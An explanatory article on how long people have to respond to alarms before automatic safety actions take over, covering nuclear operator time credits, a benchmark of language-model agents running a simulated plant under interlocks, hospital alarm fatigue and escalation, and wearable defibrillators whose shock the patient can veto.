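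The number of alarms was among the best predictors of failure in both models, although part of that link may exist because mishandled faults set off further alarms. Reaction time, measured until the participant switched the relevant equipment to manual control, did not help predict success. Monitoring only how quickly operators first respond may therefore reveal little about whether they can handle a fault.

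### Nuclear reactors: the first half hour

Nuclear regulators rely less on the operator at the start of an accident. In the US, General Design Criterion 20 of the federal reactor regulations requires the protection system to start the necessary safety systems automatically. This is because a pressurised-water reactor can lose most of its cooling water in under a minute after a large pipe break, before anybody could read the alarms and choose a procedure.

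Slower accidents leave more room for judgement. In Germany and the UK, among other countries, safety analyses by convention give operators no credit for the first 30 minutes, so automatic systems must keep the reactor safe on their own for that long. Operators may act earlier, but the design cannot depend on it. Under this rule, the operator in the pressure example would get no credit. The half hour is a judgement about how long people should have to understand a confusing situation, not a measured response time. The rule is easy to check and rules out the argument that a good crew could do the job in 12 minutes. However, it requires more automatic equipment, which can break down or start when it isn't needed.

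The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 replaces the single cut-off with two times added together. The first is a minimum time for diagnosis, which is longer for rarer and more serious events. The second is the time for carrying out the actions, which is longer for work outside the control room. If the total fits into the time available, designers may give the task to an operator. Otherwise they should automate it. The minimum times are based on expert judgement and simulator exercises. This approach suits individual tasks better than a flat half hour, which allows the same time for pressing one button as for realigning a cooling system, but it depends on someone estimating each step properly.

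### Testing the times

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on manual actions calls for testing estimates of how long operators need with actual crews, all of whom must finish in time. Crews work through the accident in a full-scale copy of the control room while observers time the diagnosis and each action. For tasks elsewhere in the plant, staff walk to the equipment and act out the steps. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift, so the measured times are probably too short. This is one reason to insist on a margin.

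Other industries have less excuse for skipping such tests than they once did, since simulators are now common. An untested estimate of response time can be badly wrong, as Boeing's was for 737 MAX pilots. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025), which sets rules for the particle accelerators at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, requires developers to test a new alarm system with real operators in a simulation before putting it into service. If an alarm has a time limit, the tests must show that operators reliably have more time than the task takes.

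The same guide requires any information about the time available to be displayed live in the alarm. This is harder when the deadline depends on a pressure or temperature instead of a clock. The software in *OperAItor* estimates the remaining time by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. In the pressure example, at 3.6 bar, that gives (4.0 − 3.6) ÷ 0.05 = 8 minutes until the interlock acts. If the fault worsens and the rate doubles, the estimate immediately drops to 4 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz treat the estimate only as a short-term indicator, and operators should know that the countdown can jump.

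### Language models in the operator's place

Vyas and Mercangöz built their simulated plant to test whether AI agents based on language models could do part of the operator's job. The agents diagnose a fault and propose up to three commands at a time, such as starting a spare pump or changing a target pressure. They cannot alter or bypass the interlocks. In 20 scenarios with one or more faults and no intervention, the plant stopped 18 times, at a cost of $399,000 under the benchmark's assumed prices.

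The researchers compared several ways of checking a proposed action before the plant carries it out. A second call to the same language model can judge the proposal, a simulation can predict the next 30 minutes, or fixed rules can check the evidence, the agent's authority and the operating procedures. With such checks, agents based on three small models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) cut the number of plant stops to between 5 and 8 and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. The researchers found no single action that would have prevented a stop in four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling.

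With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the plant stopped 13 times when nothing checked the model's proposals, 15 times when the model judged them itself, and 7 times when fixed rules did. After four rejected proposals, the system defaults to sending no new command. That is acceptable here because normal control and the interlocks keep working, but on a plant without interlocks it could lead to an explosion.

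The simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. More importantly for response windows, the researchers stopped the plant's clock while an agent was deciding, so an agent that took an hour would have scored as well as one that took a second. The benchmark measures whether agents choose good actions, but not whether they do so in time. An agent would have to pass a test with the clock running before a safety analysis could rely on it even as much as on an ordinary operator.

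## Hospital monitors: too many alarms and slow answers

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one of them crosses a limit. If nobody comes, the alarm usually continues until the measurement returns to normal. Unlike a chemical plant's interlock, which can turn off the heating without an operator, the monitor cannot clear a blocked airway. The patient therefore depends on a nurse, who often has other patients and hears many alarms that need no action.

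### From the sensor to the nurse

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) describes the path of an alarm in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. The monitor averages a baby's oxygen level over 10 seconds. If the level drops below 80% and stays there for another 10 seconds, the monitor raises a critical alarm. The alarm appears at the bedside, at the central nursing station and on the nurse's handheld device. If the level has not recovered after 45 seconds and nobody has silenced the alarm, the system repeats it. A slow heartbeat triggers an alarm without the 10-second delay.

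The nurse then decides whether to go. Of the 56 nurses who answered a questionnaire, only 23% said they go straight to the room when a critical alarm sounds. Most look at the handheld device first and consider what they know about the baby.

Some hospitals send unanswered alerts to a backup. *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a ward in Taiwan where an alert goes to the assigned nurse's phone and, if there is no response within 20 seconds, also to the nursing station. These alerts come from call buttons and from mattresses that detect a patient getting out of bed, not from vital-sign monitors, but monitor alarms could follow the same steps.

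Joshi and colleagues cite research linking episodes of low oxygen longer than 60 seconds to death and disability in very premature babies, born at 27 weeks or earlier. When nurses in the Dutch unit reached the room within 90 seconds, they took a median of 55 seconds. Adding the 10-second delay gives 65 seconds before the nurse has touched the baby. However, the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted only 10 seconds, so most of these babies recovered before anybody could have reached them.

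### Filming nurses' responses

The best measurements of alert fatigue in hospitals come from two video studies at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. For the first, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers judged whether each alarm was correct and found that only 12.9% of the intensive care alarms and 1.0% of the ward alarms called for treatment or a consultation. A ward nurse who went to the bedside for every alarm would make about 99 unnecessary trips for each useful one.

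Better sensors would remove only some of these nuisance alarms. In intensive care, 95% of the heart rate alarms were correct, but only 1% needed action. A crying child's heart rate, for example, may really be above the limit. By contrast, only 24% of the oxygen alarms on the ward were correct.

The researchers measured how long nurses outside the room took to enter it or look in through a door or window. These times don't include how long the nurse then took to act on the problem. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. The table shows how these times varied with the number of nuisance alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

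| Nuisance alarms in previous 2 hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest tenth of responses went from taking at least 25 minutes to taking more than an hour. A hospital that tracked only the median would miss this delay on the ward, although slow responses are the most likely to harm a patient.

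The pattern fits alert fatigue but does not prove it. The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may respond more slowly because they are busier. The top row for intensive care is based on 70 alarms and the bottom row on only 27. The researchers also favoured patients with many alarms, so the figures do not represent an average patient. Four of the nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras, so ordinary responses may be slower.

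The second study was larger and adjusted for more factors. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, it covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, or 1 in 235. This time, the number of nuisance alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

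This weakens the claim that a noisy two hours makes a nurse slower. Nurses could still have learned to respond more slowly over a longer period, because every nurse on the unit worked with alarms that almost never mattered. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 minutes for the others. The more experienced nurses may have become less attentive, or better at recognising alarms that can wait.

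### Ignoring alarms and ranking them

A nurse who takes ten minutes to respond may have stopped paying attention to alarms, or may have judged correctly that the patient was safe. The second Philadelphia study provides good evidence that nurses were using judgement. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They responded about twice as fast if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and more slowly when family members were in the room, presumably because a parent could call for help.

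According to the hospital, nurses responded to alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes overall. This is reassuring, but the definition may exaggerate the difference. In the first study, an alarm counted as needing action if it led to treatment or a consultation, or if it should have but staff missed the problem. If a patient recovers before a nurse arrives, reviewers may class the alarm as a nuisance because there is nothing left to treat. With only 50 alarms that needed action, a few dangerous delays could also go unnoticed in the average.

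Nurses in the Dutch unit also prioritized some alarms over others. The odds that they would respond within 90 seconds rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds that an alarm lasted, and they responded faster to unstable babies than to those with chronic illnesses. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of critical alarms. This low rate is less worrying because many of these alarms stopped within seconds, which suggests that not all of them signalled emergencies.

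Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. The two busier departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. Staff acknowledged high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that 48 more alarms an hour would add about 10 seconds to the low-severity time but less than half a second to the high-severity time. Staff under pressure seem to have postponed the less important alarms. The study measured how quickly staff acknowledged alarms, not how quickly they treated patients.

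Intensive care nurses have described both putting off less urgent alarms and neglecting alarms altogether. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 of these nurses in China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. One described assessing alarms by urgency, responding at once to urgent ones and finishing the current task before dealing with the others. Another described a colleague who showed no reaction to a device sounding right in front of him. In another account, nurses turned off blood pressure monitoring to stop the alarm, which left them with no alarm to assess if the patient's pressure collapsed.

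Experience can encourage neglect because ignoring an alarm usually has no consequences. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, a nurse manager said that alarm-related accidents seemed rare, so she sometimes paid less attention to alarms. If 1% of a ward's alarms need action, a nurse who ignores all of them is right 99% of the time. According to Zhu and colleagues, 98 alarm-related incidents, including 80 in which the patient died, were reported to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, between January 2009 and June 2012.

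Nurses need to know what set off an alarm to judge how urgent it is. In the first Philadelphia study, the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the text was the same for a stopped heart and a loose sensor. More than half of the Dutch nurses wanted to see the patient's waveforms on their handheld devices, which would let them check an alarm without walking to the room. This could save more time than making the alarm louder.

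### Waiting a few seconds before the alarm sounds

The main technical remedy is to delay the alarm briefly, so that it sounds only if the measurement does not return to normal. The delay works like the countdown on a fall-detecting watch, except that the patient's recovery cancels the alarm, rather than a response from the wearer.

An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 patients on ventilators in Utah and recorded 1,214 alarms, or about six an hour (Görges, 2011, *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*; study first published in 2009). A nurse with two such patients would get about 12 an hour, twice the process industry's target for steady operation.

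Staff took relevant action within five minutes of 23% of the alarms. Most of this was technical work such as restarting a pump, and only 5% of the alarms led to action on the patient. For another 36%, nobody qualified to deal with the alarm came. Görges classified the remaining 41% as "ignored", although this mostly meant that a qualified person was in the room and did nothing, perhaps for good reason.

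The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. A 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the alarms that led to no action, and a 19-second delay 67%. Görges also proposed that monitors detect routine care such as washing a patient or suctioning the airway, which often sets off ventilator alarms. Together with the 19-second delay, this would have cut the number of alarms that led to no action from 934 to 274.

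If the delay removed none of the 280 useful alarms, the share of alarms that give a nurse something to do would rise from 23% to 48%. But the delay would probably remove some useful alarms, because a real problem can also last less than 19 seconds.

When the event is real and lasting, the delay uses up 19 seconds of the time available to respond. That is about 10% of the 3.3 minutes that intensive care nurses in the first Philadelphia study took to look at a patient, but 26% of the 1.2 minutes that medical unit nurses in the second study took for a lethal heart rhythm. In a commentary on the study, *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, Pierson (2009) asked whether the delay would be safe and suggested that alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing should still sound immediately. This exception would have little effect on the number of alarms, since such alarms are a small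 share of the total. In the Dutch unit, they made up about 3% of critical alarms when no nurse was in the room.

Fewer alarms might also help nurses respond faster. In the first Philadelphia study, the median response time in intensive care was 4.7 minutes shorter when the patient had set off fewer than 30 nuisance alarms instead of 30 to 79. If delaying alarms produced even a tenth of that improvement, nurses would respond about 28 seconds faster, which would more than offset the 19-second delay. But the second study found no such effect, so a hospital cannot count on faster responses to make up for the delay. Görges calculated the reductions from recorded alarms and did not test delayed alarms on patients.

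Hospitals can also change the limit at which an alarm sounds. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* uses 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients on general wards to predict the number of low-oxygen alarms at different settings. The table gives alarms per patient per day.

| Delay | Limit 81% | Limit 85% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
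| 30 s | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 s | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

With a limit of 89% and a 20-second delay, four patients would produce about 115 alarms a day. Lowering the limit to 85% would reduce this to 19, and doubling the delay as well would leave 11. Lowering the limit has the larger effect, but it is harder to predict how much later an alarm will sound. Doubling the delay adds 20 seconds, while a patient whose oxygen is falling slowly might take an hour to go from 89% to 85%.

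Delays can also miss low oxygen when a patient's level hovers around the limit. In the simulation in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, the alarm resets whenever the oxygen level rises back above the limit. With a 19-second delay, a patient who repeatedly spends 15 seconds below the limit and 2 seconds above it would never trigger an alarm, even though their oxygen is low 88% of the time. A second rule could catch this by adding up the time below the limit over, say, five minutes.

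A delay does not remove nuisance alarms that outlast it. In *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*, a randomised pilot trial on two surgical wards, the system waited 30 seconds after an oxygen alarm began before paging a nurse, to reduce false alarms. The paper cites another hospital that set its oxygen limit as low as 80% and still had 4.1 alarms per patient per day, half of them nuisance alarms such as a sensor that had come off. A detached sensor stays detached for more than 30 seconds, so the monitor needs to detect this and send a different message.

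A hospital that introduces longer delays should therefore track patients' condition as well as the number of alarms. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports both alarms per hour and the percentage of time that babies' oxygen saturation stayed between 90% and 95%. The second measure could reveal whether longer delays led to later care.

### Passing the alarm to a second nurse

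A delay doesn't help when the assigned nurse is treating another patient. In the Dutch survey, 52% of nurses wanted alarms to go to a "buddy" nurse while they were busy, but they rarely told the buddy they were about to start a task.

On the Taiwanese ward with the 20-second handover, nurses took an average of 59 seconds to deal with an alert, compared with 146 seconds on three wards with an older system. The new system also showed the reason for each alert, let nurses speak to patients by phone and had a better bed sensor, so the comparison can't show how much the handover contributed. Wen and colleagues observed 230 alerts and surveyed nurses, but did not measure whether fewer patients fell.

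Nurses using the new system have to go to the patient's bedside to cancel a bed-exit alert, much as a captain has to go to the bridge to cancel a ship's watch alarm. On the older wards, they could cancel it from the nursing station. More nurses found these alerts cumbersome under the new system, but fewer considered them the easiest alerts to ignore.

Another design lets the nurse start the handover. Relias Media's *Bedside alarms reduced up to 74% in some units* describes a pilot in which nurses received high-priority alarms on a phone or pager and could press a button to pass them to a backup. A busy nurse can do this immediately instead of waiting for a timeout, but the button doesn't help if the nurse doesn't notice the alarm, so a good system would also have a timer. The reduction of up to 74% was in the number of alarms. It isn't evidence that the backup helped, because the hospital's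 units had also changed their alarm limits, and passing an alarm to a colleague doesn't make the monitor sound less often.

The review *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) recommends timed escalation for life-threatening alarms. It reports that replacing one-way pagers with two-way devices raised the share of messages with a confirmed reply from as low as 19% to as high as 100%. Because staff can reply on two-way devices, the system can alert the next person only when nobody has answered. Confirmed replies, like the response times in Taiwan and the alarm counts in the American pilot, are not patient outcomes, so these results support escalation as a way to reach somebody but don't show that it saves lives.

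Escalation can also spread alert fatigue to more people. In the first Philadelphia study, three-quarters of the ward alarms had no response after 3.2 minutes. If the hospital had passed unanswered alarms to a second nurse after 3 minutes, that nurse would have received more than three-quarters of all ward alarms, and nearly all would have been nuisance alarms. AAMI (2017), an American association for medical technology, warns that sending alarms to phones will not reduce fatigue unless hospitals limit which alarms they send. The same applies to backups, so a hospital should first remove most nuisance alarms and then escalate the serious ones that remain.

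Training can help reduce false alarms. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on adjusting and handling alarms. False alarms fell from 552 to 255. The number of effective responses also fell, from 270 to 245, but the share of alarms that received one rose from 39% to 47% because there were fewer alarms. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

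A cheaper intervention is to remind nurses of what they have learned. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who received a reminder tool had response times about 15% to 23% shorter. That would shorten a 9.8-minute response by about 1.5 to 2.3 minutes, several times the length of a 19-second delay.

### Kaiser Permanente: remote nurses check the alert first

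Hospitals have more time to filter alerts if software can predict hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. The American health system Kaiser Permanente introduced such software, the Advance Alert Monitor, at 19 of its hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. Every hour, it uses electronic medical records to estimate how likely an adult outside intensive care is to deteriorate within the next 12 hours. When the risk crosses a threshold, the alert goes to a remote nurse, who reviews the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid-response team if the alert seems to warrant it.

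The remote nurse spares ward staff many nuisance alerts. Even a half-hour review would use only about 4% of a 12-hour warning, though some patients deteriorate soon after the alert. The same arrangement would not work for a stopped heart, because half an hour would be far too long to wait.

Gabriel Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme in 2020 in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. About 8% of hospital stays reached the alert threshold. The researchers compared 15,487 of these stays at hospitals where the system was running with 28,462 at hospitals that had not yet introduced it. After they adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the system. This study measured a patient outcome, which the studies of escalation to a second nurse did not. But the hospitals were not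 randomised, and the result is for the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the software, the remote nurses or the rapid-response teams.

In 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues published *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, a randomised trial of CONCERN, which predicts deterioration partly from how often nurses check a patient and what they write down. They assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue with usual care, and followed 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was about 36% lower with the system, while unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common. Staff may have moved patients sooner because of the warnings. Counting such transfers only as failures would have made the system look harmful.

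CONCERN shows its risk score directly to the staff caring for the patient, without a remote nurse screening it first. An early warning can therefore help without such screening, at least when it appears as a score that staff can consult and not as another alarm. Neither study compared the same warnings with and without screening, so it is unknown whether screening would improve the results further.

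## Wearable defibrillators: a shock unless the patient presses a button

A wearable defibrillator can treat the patient, whereas a hospital monitor can only call a nurse. Doctors prescribe it to people whose risk of a fatal heart rhythm may last only a few months, for instance after a heart attack. The patient wears a vest under their clothes, with electrodes that record the heartbeat and pads that can deliver an electric shock. A monitor at the waist holds the battery and two buttons. The device gives the shock unless the patient presses both buttons, so it uses a veto window.

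The defibrillator monitors the heart for two dangerous rhythms. In *ventricular fibrillation*, the heart's main chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, so the patient collapses within seconds and usually dies within minutes without a shock. In *ventricular tachycardia*, the chambers beat very fast but may still pump enough blood to keep the patient awake and able to press the buttons.

### From the first abnormal beat to the shock

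Most studies cover the LifeVest, made by the American company ZOLL. The table combines the detection times from *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) with the order of warnings from *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Reek, Burri and colleagues).

| Step | Time since the rhythm began |
|---|---|
| The vest recognises a dangerous rhythm | 5 to 6 s |
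| It confirms the rhythm and starts to vibrate | 15 to 16 s |
| A siren sounds and grows louder, and a voice tells the patient to press the buttons | after the vibration starts |
| The pads release gel, and a voice warns bystanders not to touch the patient | just before the shock |
| Shock | about 45 s (median) |

The gel helps the pads conduct the shock and reduces burns. If the rhythm continues, the vest can give up to five shocks before it starts the whole cycle again.

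The designers wanted the vest to shock only if a tachycardia had lasted at least 30 seconds, so they made the alarms last at least that long. The vest keeps checking the heartbeat during the alarms and stops the sequence if the rate falls and stays down. The patient therefore has time to respond, and the tachycardia may end without a shock.

Trials of implanted defibrillators support the second reason for waiting. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes one with 1,902 patients, in which some devices waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24. The longer wait reduced the number of treatments by 37% without significantly increasing fainting or deaths. At 200 beats a minute, though, 40 beats take only 12 seconds, so the trial doesn't show that waiting 45 seconds is safe.

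Doctors can set the vest to wait 25 to 40 seconds for fibrillation and 60 to 180 seconds for tachycardia, which usually leaves more time. *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators* (Ringquist, Bianco and Tung, 2026) studied American patients whose vests had the default settings of 25 and 60 seconds. Among those who did not press the buttons, the median time to shock was 33 seconds for tachycardias above 170 beats a minute and 67 seconds for slower ones. If detection takes 15 seconds, a shock at 33 seconds leaves only about 18 seconds for the alarms, well short of the original 30.

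### Why only the patient may press the buttons

The patient has to hold down both buttons at the same time, and the warnings resume if they let go. The vest needs this rule because a patient who is awake now may faint ten seconds later, and their fingers will then slip off the buttons. A ship's watch alarm needs the opposite rule, so holding down its button has no effect.

ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, a card for ambulance crews, describes the buttons as a test of consciousness that only the patient should take. The vest cannot detect who is pressing them. If a relative holds them down to spare an unconscious patient the shock, the vest treats the patient as conscious and withholds treatment that could save them. The only safeguards against this mistake are a spoken warning and whatever training the family has had. Crews may give chest compressions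 until the vest's voice announces that a shock is coming, and must then let go of the patient.

### Why the vest acts without permission

A defibrillator that waited for the patient's approval would not shock the patients who most need it, because they are unconscious. Waiting for someone else to approve would also take too long, and the patient may be alone.

An unneeded shock usually does less harm than failing to give a needed one, because untreated fibrillation is nearly always fatal. An unneeded shock is painful and often traumatic for someone who is awake. Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024) point out in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* that it can also set off a dangerous rhythm or stop the heart. But deaths from it seem to be rare. In *The Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, Magnusson, Pergolizzi and LeQuang cite a study of 8,058 patients in which 159 received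 inappropriate shocks and none died as a result.

The patient's silence also makes a real emergency more likely. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows by how much. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of alarms are real, that 95% of patients with a real emergency fail to respond, and that 5% of patients with a false alarm also fail to respond. Then

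P(real | silence) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 68%.

Out of 1,000 alarms, 95 real ones and 45 false ones get no response from the patient. The probability of an emergency therefore rises from 10% to 68% when the patient doesn't press the buttons, and falls to 0.6% (5 real alarms out of 860) when the patient does.

The result depends on people rarely ignoring false alarms. If half of them ignored one, silence would raise the probability only to about 17%. This is why silence is much weaker evidence of an emergency in a driverless taxi, where a passenger who doesn't answer is usually asleep.

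### Silence in real patients

Kovacs and colleagues studied 456 Swiss patients, who had 10,653 alarms. Only 111 of these, or 1%, were for a real ventricular rhythm. If the other invented numbers were right, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1% to just 16% when the patient didn't press the button, and most shocks would have been mistakes, but none were.

One reason is that most false alarms end by themselves. In 72% of the Swiss alarms, the vest detected an abnormal rhythm for less than 30 seconds, so the patient did not have to respond. Patients stopped the longer false alarms, but they also held off the shock in 89 of the 111 real episodes. Of the other 22, 17 ended in a shock and 5 stopped early. Patients therefore failed to respond in far fewer real episodes than the invented 95%, but a lack of response was still strong evidence of a real episode because no false alarm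 lasted through the whole window without a response.

Larger studies do find mistaken shocks. *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports VEST, the main randomised trial, which ran mainly in the US and Poland. *Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy* (Duncker, Marijon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest observational study of the LifeVest and covers 19,598 German patients. The table also includes two single-hospital studies, one from Berlin and one from Hamburg.

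| Patients | Typical period | Appropriately shocked | Inappropriately shocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEST, 1,524 given a vest | 3 months | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Germany, 19,598 | 2 months | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Berlin, 134 | 2 months | 2.2% | 0 |
| Hamburg, 436 | 7 weeks | 0 | 0 |

In the German study, 395 of 545 shocks (72%) were appropriate. In VEST, 20 of the 29 patients shocked (69%) had needed a shock. These figures are close to the 68% in the invented example only by coincidence, because much less than 10% of alarms are real.

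### False alarms that patients do answer

Doctors at the Hamburg hospital reviewed 3,135 alarms and found that only 38 (1.2%) were for real tachycardias. These lasted 12 seconds on average, and nobody needed a shock. Electrical noise from the electrodes caused most of the Berlin patients' 3,019 false alarms. In VEST, almost one patient in ten had more than 100 alarms in 90 days, although the median alarm lasted only 7 seconds.

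Hospital nurses respond slowly when almost every alarm is false, but wearers seem to keep responding. The Berlin patients stopped 61% of their false alarms by hand, the rest ended automatically, and none led to a shock. Unlike a nurse, a patient who ignores a false alarm may get a painful shock.

Patients can also escape the alarms by taking off the vest. On average this doesn't seem to happen much, as Swiss patients with three or more alarms a month wore the vest for as many hours a day as those with fewer. But one of the Berlin patients stopped wearing it because of frequent false alarms and then had a sudden cardiac death.

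A newer vest, the ASSURE, appears to give fewer false alarms. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Wearable Defibrillators Study Confirms Effectiveness, Safety of Kestra's ASSURE Device* (2025) reports the maker's results for 21,612 American patients, 94% of whom had no false shock alarm. The rate of inappropriate shocks was 0.0065 per patient per month. The German LifeVest figures (150 shocks in 3,538 patient-years) give a rate of about 0.0035, so fewer false alarms did not clearly mean fewer mistaken shocks. Patients who rarely hear the alarm may be less practised at stopping it, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

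### When silence or a button press misleads

A sleeping or deaf patient may fail to press the button despite being in no danger. The vest vibrates for patients who cannot hear and sounds a siren for those who are asleep, but a deaf patient in deep sleep has only the vibration to wake them. The Swiss registry did not record the time of each alarm, so it cannot show how well patients respond at night.

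Confused patients may not understand the voice instructions. According to Reek and colleagues, about 5% of patients prescribed the vest turn out to be unable to handle it safely. The manufacturer's staff train each patient for an hour or more and contact them again within days.

Panic could also set off further alarms, because the vest uses heart rate to detect danger. Dang and colleagues found that patients who repeatedly had to stop false alarms often developed a fast heartbeat from stress, and they list this kind of heartbeat among the rhythms that the vest mistook for dangerous ones.

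Patients who don't press the buttons aren't always unconscious, even when the alarm is real. Ringquist and colleagues used ZOLL's registry to study 676 patients who had received an appropriate shock for tachycardia. Only 30% of those with slower tachycardias and 50% of those with faster ones had lost consciousness. In total, 317 patients lost consciousness and 175 used the buttons, so at least 184 (27%) did neither. They may have been too dazed to respond or have decided to accept the shock. Some may have fainted without anyone recording it, because the information came from patients, relatives and doctors afterwards.

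Appropriate shocks are a less reliable count of cardiac arrests than is commonly assumed. Duncker and colleagues count each one as an arrest because a conscious patient would have prevented the shock, but in the American data many conscious patients did not. De Sensi and colleagues add that some of these tachycardias might have stopped without treatment, so the number of appropriate shocks is not the number of lives saved.

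The most dangerous error occurs when a conscious patient presses the buttons just before their rhythm gets worse. In VEST, 69 patients held off a shock at least once. Three of them received an appropriate shock within minutes but died, and a fourth died 12 hours later, also after an appropriate shock. An earlier shock might not have saved them, but being able to press the buttons clearly did not mean they were safe.

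The vest partly allows for this by repeating the alarms as long as it detects the rhythm. In the American data, the median time to shock was 50 seconds longer when patients used the buttons. Doctors normally receive an automatic notice of a real episode, but in VEST they heard about one only if it led to a shock or cardiac arrest. A patient who has held off a shock during a real tachycardia needs medical help promptly, so a sensible design would also alert an emergency service while the patient is still awake.

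### The VEST trial and the vests that nobody was wearing

In the VEST trial, Olgin and colleagues tested whether the vest saves lives. They enrolled 2,302 people who had just had a heart attack and whose hearts were pumping weakly, and randomly assigned 1,524 to a vest plus the usual medicines and 778 to the medicines alone. The main outcome was death within 90 days that was sudden or caused by an abnormal ventricular rhythm. It occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.18).

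Death rates from all causes were 3.1% and 4.9%. That difference looks significant on its own (P = 0.04), but not after most corrections for testing several outcomes. Death from any cause was the main outcome until slow recruitment led the researchers to change it.

The vest restored a normal rhythm in all 20 patients in the vest group who received an appropriate shock, and 14 of them were alive at 90 days. But only 12 of the 48 people in that group who died were wearing the vest at the time.

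The median wearing time was 18 hours a day, but most patients wore the vest either nearly all day or not at all. In a later analysis, *Impact of Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Compliance on Outcomes in the VEST Trial*, Olgin, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that about 53% of patients typically wore it for at least 22 hours a day, while 34% typically did not wear it at all. Trial staff received an alert whenever a patient wore the vest for less than 15 hours in a day, but this evidently did not persuade everyone to put it back on. Patients who had received a shock, whether needed or not, were more likely to stop wearing the vest.

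When the researchers counted patients only until they stopped wearing the vest, the death rate was 75% lower than in the group without vests. This probably exaggerates the benefit. People who keep wearing an uncomfortable vest may also be better at taking their medicines, and very ill patients may take it off in hospital. The reduction was largest, at 91%, for deaths that were not sudden, which a defibrillator should be least able to prevent. The researchers suggest that doctors may have misclassified some deaths, and they found similar results after excluding time in hospital, but neither point accounts for the differences between patients who kept wearing the vest and those who stopped.

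The vest records how many hours a patient wears it, so doctors can check. According to *Multiparameter Monitoring with a Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator*, the German Society of Cardiology advises against continuing with the vest if a patient still consistently wears it for less than 20 hours a day after more training.

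## Aircraft: landing or pulling up without the pilot

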